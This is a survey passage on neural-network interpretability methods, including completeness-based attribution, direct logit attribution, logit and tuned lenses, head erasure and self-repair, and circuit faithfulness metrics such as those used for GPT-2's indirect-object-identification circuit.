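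This contradicts a habit Sarpong and Commey found in published applied papers of claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. The claim is correct for some models, such as f(x) = x, where a score of 1 does predict the effect of a further unit. But the user has to know the shape of the model already to know whether the claim holds.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that people who read the scores this way are wrong half the time. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the scores then determine the slopes. In the construction above, all complete and linear methods agree exactly, yet their shared answer gives no information about the slope. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it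 that way.

The theorem doesn't rule out other methods. The plain gradient gives the answer for small enough changes. For larger ones, a user can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this for detecting spurious features, which samples random points near the input and reports an effect if any of them changes the output enough. It works if the model's steepness has a known limit, because a real effect then can't be confined to a spike so narrow that the samples would probably miss it. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for questions about a few features.

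### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at simple models of the form axⁿ − x at the input 1, with a drawn from the standard normal distribution. When n = 2 and the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the score is a/4 − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

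Their general claim is that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time for any baseline whose n-th power averages between 1/2 and 1. This claim is too broad because the proof omits the average of the baseline itself. With n = 2 and a single baseline point of 0.8, the condition holds but the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. So even for a model this simple, how misleading a score is depends heavily on the baseline.

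Their experiments with real data are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded what the model did. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change and identified the features to which the model was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input), did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests concerned individual pixels, and one pixel rarely matters much to a classifier, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap picks out the right region.

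The baseline mattered here too. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature at its minimum, but a user can't tell from the scores in advance which baseline will work.

Scores can also differ between two models that behave identically on all real data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) studies forecasting models whose inputs depend on each other. In a simplified version of its second scenario, two past values x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the models x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ always make the same forecast. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (0, 1) for the first model and (−1, 2) for the second. Both pairs sum to 1. The paper counts the nonzero score for x₁ as an error, and all eight methods it tested made this error. But lowering x₁ alone to 0 would raise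 the second model's output by 1, as the score of −1 implies. The score therefore describes the function accurately, but it is misleading about the data the model will run on, where x₁ never changes without x₂.

### Completeness within regions

If one equation on the whole input is too weak, a designer can add equations on its parts. In *Soft Local Completeness* (ICCV 2025), Haddad, Barkan and colleagues call completeness "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition" for good explanations. To show that it isn't sufficient, they give every pixel the same score, scaled so that the scores sum to the change in output. The resulting map satisfies completeness but explains nothing. They argue that completeness isn't necessary because several methods without it do well in tests.

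Their own method covers parts of the image with black patches and runs the model on what remains. The completeness gap for a mask m is

[f(xᵐ) − f(b)] − (sum of the scores of the visible pixels),

where xᵐ is the masked image and b is an entirely black one. The method generates many random masks and adjusts the scores, over 500 steps, to make the squared gaps small for all of them at once. It also penalises maps that are jagged or spread out.

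For example, suppose a model's response to a photograph of an owl is 0.8, and it remains 0.8 in three copies with different areas blacked out. The visible scores must then sum to 0.8 in all four cases. If no score is negative, the whole 0.8 must lie in the strip that is visible every time, which contains the owl. Each mask adds an equation about the same scores, whereas repeating the ordinary check on a new image adds as many unknown scores as before. Because each mask is an intervention, the equations also reflect what the model does when part of the input is missing.

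When inputs interact, no set of scores can satisfy all the equations. For the model 10ab, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the response is 10 with both visible and 0 with either one alone. Minimising the squared gaps with the paper's weighting, and without the extra penalties, gives each input a score of 2.5. The scores sum to 5, half the 10 that ordinary completeness requires. Haddad and colleagues accept such failures, which is why they call their version soft. The remaining gap is useful because it measures how far the model is from being a simple sum over regions.

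Haddad and colleagues compared their method with 14 others on four image networks. In the main tests, they revealed pixels in order of score and measured how quickly the model's confidence rose, then hid them in the same order and measured how quickly it fell. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table.

| Test | Regional completeness | Best other method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
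| Revealing minus hiding, DenseNet201 | 51.4 | 46.7 | 32.9 |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Overlap with the object's outline, ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The large lead on the first row is partly expected, because the method fits its scores to the model's responses to masked images and the test also measures responses to masked images. FunnyBirds is a more independent test, since it uses artificial birds from which researchers can remove a beak or a wing, and the networks saw such altered birds in training. The lead there is smaller, and with another network, ViT-Base, it shrinks to 0.88 against 0.87. On outlines, the DIX method did best on average, although a model need not use a whole object to recognise it.

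The results do support the claim about necessity. Grad-CAM, which does not satisfy completeness, scored 44.9 on the first test, well above integrated gradients, which satisfies it.

### Attribution without the completeness axiom

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, go further and drop completeness altogether. Their objection is that the usual axioms leave too little room. They combine completeness with linearity and with the rule that an irrelevant input scores zero, and show that for a smooth model the scores must have the form

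gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder.

With a baseline of zeros, the first part is the gradient times the input, one of the oldest attribution methods. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the size of the remainder has an upper limit that grows with the number of inputs and the model's curvature. The remainder is zero for a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may therefore carry over to every method that obeys the axioms.

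The argument is convincing for nearly linear models but weaker for ReLU networks, whose outputs have sharp corners. Taimeskhanov and Garreau smooth the corners slightly, but the less they smooth, the greater the curvature, so their bound on the remainder grows without limit. These corners are also where integrated gradients was meant to improve on the gradient, as in the network whose output rises to 1 and then stays flat.

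They start from very simple models instead of the axioms. Each of these models outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose scores for these models, then build other models as weighted sums of them. They keep only linearity as a requirement, and different choices of scores lead to different methods, including several existing ones. For two inputs between 0 and 1, one natural choice makes the score of x₁ the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its whole range.

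This has a drawback. For the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), the scores are 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output. The 1/2 is the model's average output, and subtracting it from both scores would make the score for x₂ zero. Without that subtraction, users have to read the scores as levels, because they do not measure what each input contributed.

### A test that complete methods cannot fail

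Some evaluations measure faithfulness by checking how closely a method's scores add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey observe in their July 2026 taxonomy that complete methods "pass trivially", while methods not designed to match this sum are penalized. A benchmark that includes this measure therefore rewards complete methods for how they are defined, and their scores on it can differ only through numerical error.

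Infidelity, a stricter measure in the same survey, is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict the effects of many different changes to the input. If the scores are per unit of input and the only change considered is replacing the whole input with the baseline, this reduces to the completeness check. When other changes are included, a complete method can fail, but the result then depends on which changes the evaluator selects.

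Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to a few choices, such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of a missing feature. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, along with the result of a randomisation test and at least one measure of faithfulness. They do not conclude that people should abandon complete methods, and in biomedical work they report a preference for methods that satisfy completeness exactly, alongside comparison of several methods and evaluation by domain experts. With such a method, a clinician gets scores that account for the whole prediction, but could still misread a score as the effect of changing a patient's treatment.

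### Is completeness worth having?

Completeness gives scores a scale, because they are in the units of the output and must add up to the change in it. If the output changes by 10, a score of 2 represents the same amount of output whichever input receives it. Defenders of completeness argue that scores without this constraint hardly count as attributions, since a method could double them all without contradicting anything.

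Sceptics reply that attributions don't need to add up to the right total. They argue that the model's behaviour near the baseline is irrelevant to most questions about the actual input, and that when inputs act jointly there may be no sensible way to divide the credit. They make the same objection to Shapley values and to dividing credit for decisions in general.

The model 10ab supports part of each position. Removing either input lowers the output by 10. These two effects don't add up to the output, but the size of each is meaningful on its own because it is the result of an experiment. Someone who has to divide a bill of 10 between two parties, however, needs shares that add up, such as the complete scores of 5 and 5. Completeness seems worth requiring when the user has a total to divide, and of little value when the user wants to know what would happen if something changed.

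The case is different again inside a network, where some researchers use integrated gradients to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Activations have no natural set of axes, since one can describe the same vector in rotated coordinates. Suppose one axis points straight from the baseline to the actual activation. Only that coordinate differs between the two, so it should receive all the credit. It always does on the straight path that integrated gradients uses, because the other coordinates stay constant. On a curved path, another coordinate can receive credit by changing and then returning to its starting value. Defenders of integrated gradients regard this difference as a reason to prefer it to other path methods.

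The sum of the attributions is harder to maintain across layers. A natural baseline for each layer is its average activation, but passing one layer's average forward does not generally produce the next layer's average. If a ReLU receives −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average input is 0. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the ReLU's average output is 1/2. Scores for successive layers then use mismatched baselines, so their totals do not agree.

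Averaging scores over many inputs can also hide connections that matter. A connection that scores 3 on one input and −3 on another averages zero, although it mattered both times. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by squaring the scores, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 3. This is a usable measure of the connection's strength, but it no longer satisfies completeness.

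## Since 2020: dividing a logit among a transformer's parts

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so with one simplification, a logit is a sum with a term for each part of the model. Dividing it this way doesn't require choosing a baseline or a path. Researchers call this direct logit attribution and use it to find the parts behind a prediction. The terms always add up to the logit, but they don't show how later parts of the model respond to earlier ones.

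### From the residual stream to a logit

An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each move information between positions in their own way. Let e be the vector with which a position starts (its embedding), aᵢ the output of the i-th head, and mⱼ the output of the j-th MLP. The final residual stream at that position is

r = e + Σ aᵢ + Σ mⱼ.

Some models also add constant bias vectors to the sum. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its sum includes terms for 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding.

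The model then normalizes the stream. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Finally, the model takes the dot product of the result with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from the division by σ, all of these steps are linear or add a constant, so they combine into one direction w for each token and one constant c:

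logit = (w · r) ÷ σ + c.

The simplification is to hold σ at the value it had in the actual run. Replacing r by its sum then gives

logit = (w · e) ÷ σ + Σ (w · aᵢ) ÷ σ + Σ (w · mⱼ) ÷ σ + c.

Each part's score is the projection of its output on the token's direction, divided by σ. The equation is exact by algebra.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so researchers usually divide the difference between two tokens' logits among the transformer's parts. That difference equals the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, as Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) explain in the preprint *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. A part with a positive score favours the first token over the second.

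Here the architecture determines each score separately, whereas completeness alone would let all but one of the scores take any value. A user can choose whether to divide the model into layers or more finely into heads, but a layer's score is just the sum of its heads' scores, so the remaining uncertainty is about what a score means.

### What a frozen scale leaves out

σ depends on every part, because each one changes the vector that the model normalizes. Suppose for simplicity that the model divides the stream by its length. One part writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4), so the length is 5. If the token's direction is (1, 0), the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. The frozen calculation, which holds the length at 5, attributes 0.6 to the first part and 0 to the second. But without the second part the length would be 3 and the logit would be 1, so the second part lowers the logit by 0.4.

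Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let LayerNorm compute a new scale, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The scores add up to the logit in every run, so checking their sum does not reveal the error.

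They also made versions of GPT-2 in which this error is zero, by replacing σ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time and continuing to train the model so that it could adapt. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms intact. Predictions got slightly worse, and the altered models were overconfident.

The overconfidence may come partly from a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP. These have large weights but shift all logits by about the same amount, so they contribute almost nothing to the difference between any two. They act by changing LayerNorm's scale. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of them at their average activation in GPT-2 Medium, the model's predictions got worse, but doing the same in the version without LayerNorm had no effect. Someone who ranked neurons by their contributions to logit differences would overlook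 them.

### The logit lens

The same algebra can show how a prediction develops across layers. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist used a method called the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's final normalization and token directions to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as if each were the last. After layer 10, for example, it shows which tokens score highest based on the running total, using a normalization scale computed from the stream at that point.

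In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the final residual stream as the intermediate stream plus all later updates. The logit lens sets those updates to zero. No updates remain after the last layer, so the lens must reproduce the model's output there. A mismatch at that layer reveals a bug, but a match is no evidence about the readings at earlier layers.

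Those readings assume, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states, that the model already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. They measured this bias as the divergence between the lens's average prediction and the model's, which was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

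Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned matrix A and a learned vector b to the intermediate stream h before decoding it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b).

Each layer has its own A and b, which are trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The bias fell sharply and the predictions improved. But the tuned lens was trained to agree with the final output, so Belrose and colleagues added a causal test. They found the directions in the stream that the lens was most sensitive to and ablated them in the model itself. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

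### Lenses in 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, conclusions can depend heavily on the choice of lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common words dominate the top predictions in early layers under the tuned lens, while words outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate under the logit lens. The paper attributes this difference to the logit lens being unable to decode those layers. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers is 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned lens. In the same paper's trace of how a model gets from "best" to "worst", the relevant parts first appear six layers earlier under the tuned lens.

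Matching the final output more closely can also make a lens less useful. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the final output. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts where the model has to work out something it does not write down. The paper rates it as less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

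The Anthropic paper introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the stream would change the final stream at the same and later positions, then averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens decodes Jh rather than the stream vector h. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one. The researchers also asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the lens's direction for that item with the direction for another. In 88% of trials, the substitute became one of the model's five most likely answers.

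That intervention is much better evidence than agreement at the last layer, where the Jacobian and logit lenses' outputs are "identical by construction", as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) notes. But the Jacobian lens may be only modestly better than the logit lens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, most of the measured gain comes from including effects on later positions, and versions limited to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports worse scores for the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens's readings in early layers are often noise, and *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* points out that this could be because the lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing that can be expressed in words.

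Even a clear reading shows only that the information is present. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Direct logit attribution has the same problem.

### A head whose output later heads erase

Suppose an early head adds 4 to a token's logit. In response, a later head subtracts 4, and a third part, independent of both, adds 3. The logit is therefore 3. The table compares this run with one in which a researcher has removed the early head.

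| Part | Score in the intact model | Score without the early head |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | 4 | 0 |
| Later head | −4 | 0 |
| Third part | 3 | 3 |
| Logit | 3 | 3 |

The scores for the intact model add up to the logit, and the early head ranks first. But removing the early head leaves the logit at 3, because the third part produces all of it and the later head then has nothing to cancel.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in the published version of the 2023 preprint, found this pattern in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, which all parts share, and erasing old outputs may free some of that space. To look for erasure, they measured how much of a part's output b was still present in a later stream a:

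a · b ÷ |b|².

The value is 1 if a part's output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and calculated the value for every part. The clearest case was L0H2, a head in the first layer, whose value stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

Next, they applied the same measure to the output of each later part to find which parts wrote in the opposite direction. Six of the eight heads in the third layer did so consistently, and together they typically removed about 91% of L0H2's output. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output only from the information that heads in that layer copy. The value after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on L0H2's output.

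The researchers then searched for tokens whose directions line up with L0H2's output, and wrote prompts that lead to those tokens. One prompt describes something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly ranks "bottom" above "top". Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for that ranking, as it does for "State" after a prompt about going to university at Michigan, and on two further prompts.

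If L0H2 helped work out these answers, its score should depend on the prompt. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt, and its scores hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of other high-scoring heads. L0H2 therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about. Dao and colleagues thought it might carry information about position, so the model may well need it for something else.

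The erasure is also hard to see in a list of scores. In the preprint, the combined scores of the six erasing heads correlated only weakly (−0.16) with L0H2's score on ordinary text, probably because those heads do many other things. The correlation was −0.72 when Dao and colleagues isolated the part of the heads' output that came from reading L0H2. In the published version, this part cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

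Both versions show that a correct sum can credit a head for an answer it did not help to find. They study only one head in one small model, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Self-repair

Removing a part may not reveal such errors, because later parts can change their behaviour in response. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time in a language model and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and might have encouraged such compensation.

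Suppose head A writes +3 towards the correct token, and head B writes nothing while A is active but +3 when A's output is missing. The logit is 3 with or without A, so removing A has no effect on it, even though A produced the whole logit in the intact model. Removing the early head in the erasure example also has no effect on the logit, but that is because the head's contribution never survived to the output. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check whether a later part writes against the head in the intact run.

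Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in models from several families and measured the response on ordinary training text. Self-repair was widespread but usually incomplete, and it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes later parts more than made up for the loss. One cause they identified is the final LayerNorm. Removing a head can make the stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller scale and enlarges every other contribution, even though no other part has responded. Another cause is that some neurons normally erase part of a head's output and stop when the head is removed, so erasure and self-repair can be the same mechanism.

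A small removal effect is therefore weak evidence that a part was idle. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with one from another run. They also recommend trying prompts with different correct answers, since misleading scores such as L0H2's may average out across them.

### DePass and the division of indirect effects

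*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also tracks what later layers do with a part's output. It splits the residual stream into components, for example one for each input token, and sends all of them through the remaining layers. It keeps the normalization scales, the attention weights (which determine how much each head takes from each position), and the activations of the MLP neurons fixed at their values from the ordinary run. Methods for building attribution graphs also freeze nonlinear parts.

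An attention head is linear when its attention weights are fixed, so its output for the whole stream is the sum of its outputs for the components. In the erasure example, DePass would trace the early head's +4 into the later head and attribute the resulting −4 to the early head as well. The early head's total would then be 0, which matches the effect of removing it.

DePass needs another rule for MLP neurons, because a neuron's activation is a single number that has to be divided among the components. It calculates how strongly each component drives the neuron, turns these strengths into fractions with a softmax, and divides the neuron's output in those proportions. The fractions add up to 1, so the components always sum to the original stream. Hong and colleagues present this exact reconstruction under the heading "Faithfulness and Completeness".

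Any fractions that add up to 1 would give the same total. Suppose two components drive a neuron with strengths of 2 and 0, and the neuron's output is 6. A softmax over these strengths credits the components with about 5.3 and 0.7, even though the second added nothing. Dividing in proportion to strength would give 6 and 0.

Hong and colleagues compared three such rules on factual prompts with Llama 2 7B. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The drop was 81% with the softmax rule, 65% with a rule that subtracts the lowest strength before dividing, and 59% with a proportional rule. The sum is equally exact for all three, so it can't distinguish between them. The softmax rule did best on the masking test even though it gives credit to idle components.

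The DePass paper also reports tests beyond checking that the parts add up to the whole. On factual prompts and on sentences where the model must work out who receives an object, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest harmed Llama 2 13B's answers more than removing those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, all methods did about equally well. Switching off the attention heads and neurons that DePass ranked highest also reduced accuracy faster than switching off those chosen by the alternative methods.

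In another experiment, they put a false statement into the prompt, which lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on factual questions from 58% to 10%. A classifier then marked activations as untruthful, and they used DePass to find the words responsible. Removing those words raised accuracy to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that removes the positions the classifier marked. On multiple-choice questions, though, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models they tried.

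An outside comparison is less favourable. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B by blanking out tokens in order of their scores. Each number below is the probability of the correct answer when only the top-scoring tokens remain, minus the probability when those tokens are missing, combined over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

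| Method | Exact sum by design | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | Yes | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | No | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

On film reviews, where many words share the evidence, DePass did worse than a random order. Jantsch and colleagues' own method did best, a result that calls for some caution, but its scores are far from adding up to the logit, with an average gap of 0.73 on a normalized measure.

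A word can matter because it makes a head attend to a different word, but with frozen attention weights it gets no credit for that. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it for future work. The new method from Jantsch and colleagues includes the effect by approximating how the attention weights respond, so the sum is no longer exact. On the sentences about who receives an object, their scores for all 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with the results of activation patching, which is more direct evidence about causes than an exact sum.

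### Direct effects

Direct logit attribution correctly measures a part's direct effect. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates a head's own contribution to the logits from what later layers compute from it. The score covers only the head's own contribution. In the erasure example, subtracting the early head's +4 from the final stream while leaving the later head's −4 in place would lower the logit from 3 to −1. This drop equals the early head's score of 4, provided the scale stays fixed.

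How useful a part's direct-effect score is depends on where the part sits in the model. No later layer can respond to the last MLP, so its direct effect is its whole effect, apart from its effect on the scale. Few layers can alter or erase the output of heads near the end, so their scores are a reasonable guide to which parts contribute directly to the answer. An early head may act almost entirely through later layers, so its score can be near zero even if the model depends on it. An early head's score can also be high even if later layers erase its output.

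## Since 2022: the share of behaviour a circuit recovers

Direct logit attribution scores parts one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the highest-ranked parts could produce the answer together. Since 2022, researchers have often tested this by ablating everything outside a circuit and measuring the share of the model's performance that remains, which is called the faithfulness fraction. This fraction depends on how they ablate and how they average over prompts.

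### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. In the full model, this difference averages 3.56, and the right name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

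The circuit has 26 attention heads. According to the paper, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. This is called mean ablation. It removes the information about which name is repeated and leaves the grammar intact. They did not ablate the MLPs. If F(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, and F(M) is the average for the full model, the faithfulness fraction is

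F(C) ÷ F(M).

The circuit fell short of the model by 0.46, so the fraction was 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%.

A model can still score above zero with everything ablated, so many later papers subtract that score, F(∅):

[F(C) − F(∅)] ÷ [F(M) − F(∅)].

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 2, the first formula gives 75% and the second 50%.

### Circuit completeness and minimality

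Wang and colleagues did not regard a high fraction as enough. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and answers correctly if either one works. A circuit with only one of them recovers 100% of the performance but omits half of what the model uses. They therefore added a criterion of circuit completeness, under which the circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

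|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the one mechanism in the circuit, the circuit is left with nothing while the model still answers correctly, so the gap is large.

The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, they found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.

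"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit, without the heads that work against the right name or the backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the published circuit. The simpler circuit therefore looks better on the faithfulness fraction alone, but tests with random subsets showed that it was incomplete. Omitting heads that work against the answer raises a circuit's score, which can make up for other missing parts.

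The third criterion, minimality, is that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Every head passed, although the smallest effects were only about 1% of the full logit difference. In a post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, Niels and Iván give an example in which this criterion fails. One part performs the whole task, while two others always output −1 and +1. Removing either of the two makes the answer wrong, so each counts as necessary, but removing both changes nothing.

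Wang and colleagues also predicted from their account that if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence that used the other name, the rate was 0.4%. This result provides evidence about the mechanism that the 87% figure doesn't, though they concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

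### Two ways to average

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. Computing the share for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%, more than the full model's own 100%.

The prompt-by-prompt method is also unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt contributes 10,000%.

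Now suppose the full model scores 3 on both prompts, while the circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both methods give 100%, even though the circuit doubles the model's preference on the first prompt and has no preference on the second. Averaging the sizes of the errors would reveal the mismatch, since the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the ablation methods of seven earlier papers and finds that no two are the same. It then retests the IOI circuit with different methods.

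The largest change came from ablating edges, the connections between parts, instead of nodes, the parts themselves. Wang and colleagues had described specific edges between heads but had ablated only the heads outside the circuit, which left open every connection between the remaining heads, including those not in their circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it favours the wrong one. Miller and colleagues found the result concerning because this test best matches the original hypothesis.

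Other choices also moved the score:

- Resample ablation, which uses an activation from one other prompt instead of an average, gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score.
- Prompts in which the repeated name came first ("John and Mary") scored higher than prompts in which it came second.
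- The score rose with the number of reference prompts used to compute the averages for mean ablation. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.
- Averaging the shares prompt by prompt gave substantially higher figures than dividing one average by the other.

Scores varied widely between prompts even with the method fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual prompts.

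A second circuit shows why the replacement values matter. It concerns how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The original work aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

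Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of these transformers computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. An earlier evaluation had searched for circuits with resampling and scored them against the zero-ablation answer, so all three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the two ablations, and adapted two of the methods to work with edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

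They conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. This seems right, because different ablations test different things. Zero ablation can test which parts lead GPT-2 to output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests which parts determine the name it outputs.

### Causal scrubbing

The faithfulness fraction tests whether a set of parts is sufficient, but not whether researchers have correctly described what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing such descriptions. It came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where most of the IOI circuit's discoverers worked.

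Suppose a model receives three numbers. According to a hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Part C and the third number do not matter. If this is right, A's activation for the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation for (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input. In a single run, causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows, with inputs drawn at random. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's performance should not change.

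Redwood prefers these swaps to replacing activations with zeros or averages because the swaps preserve the usual distribution of a part's activations and remove only their link to the current input. Zeros and averages can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

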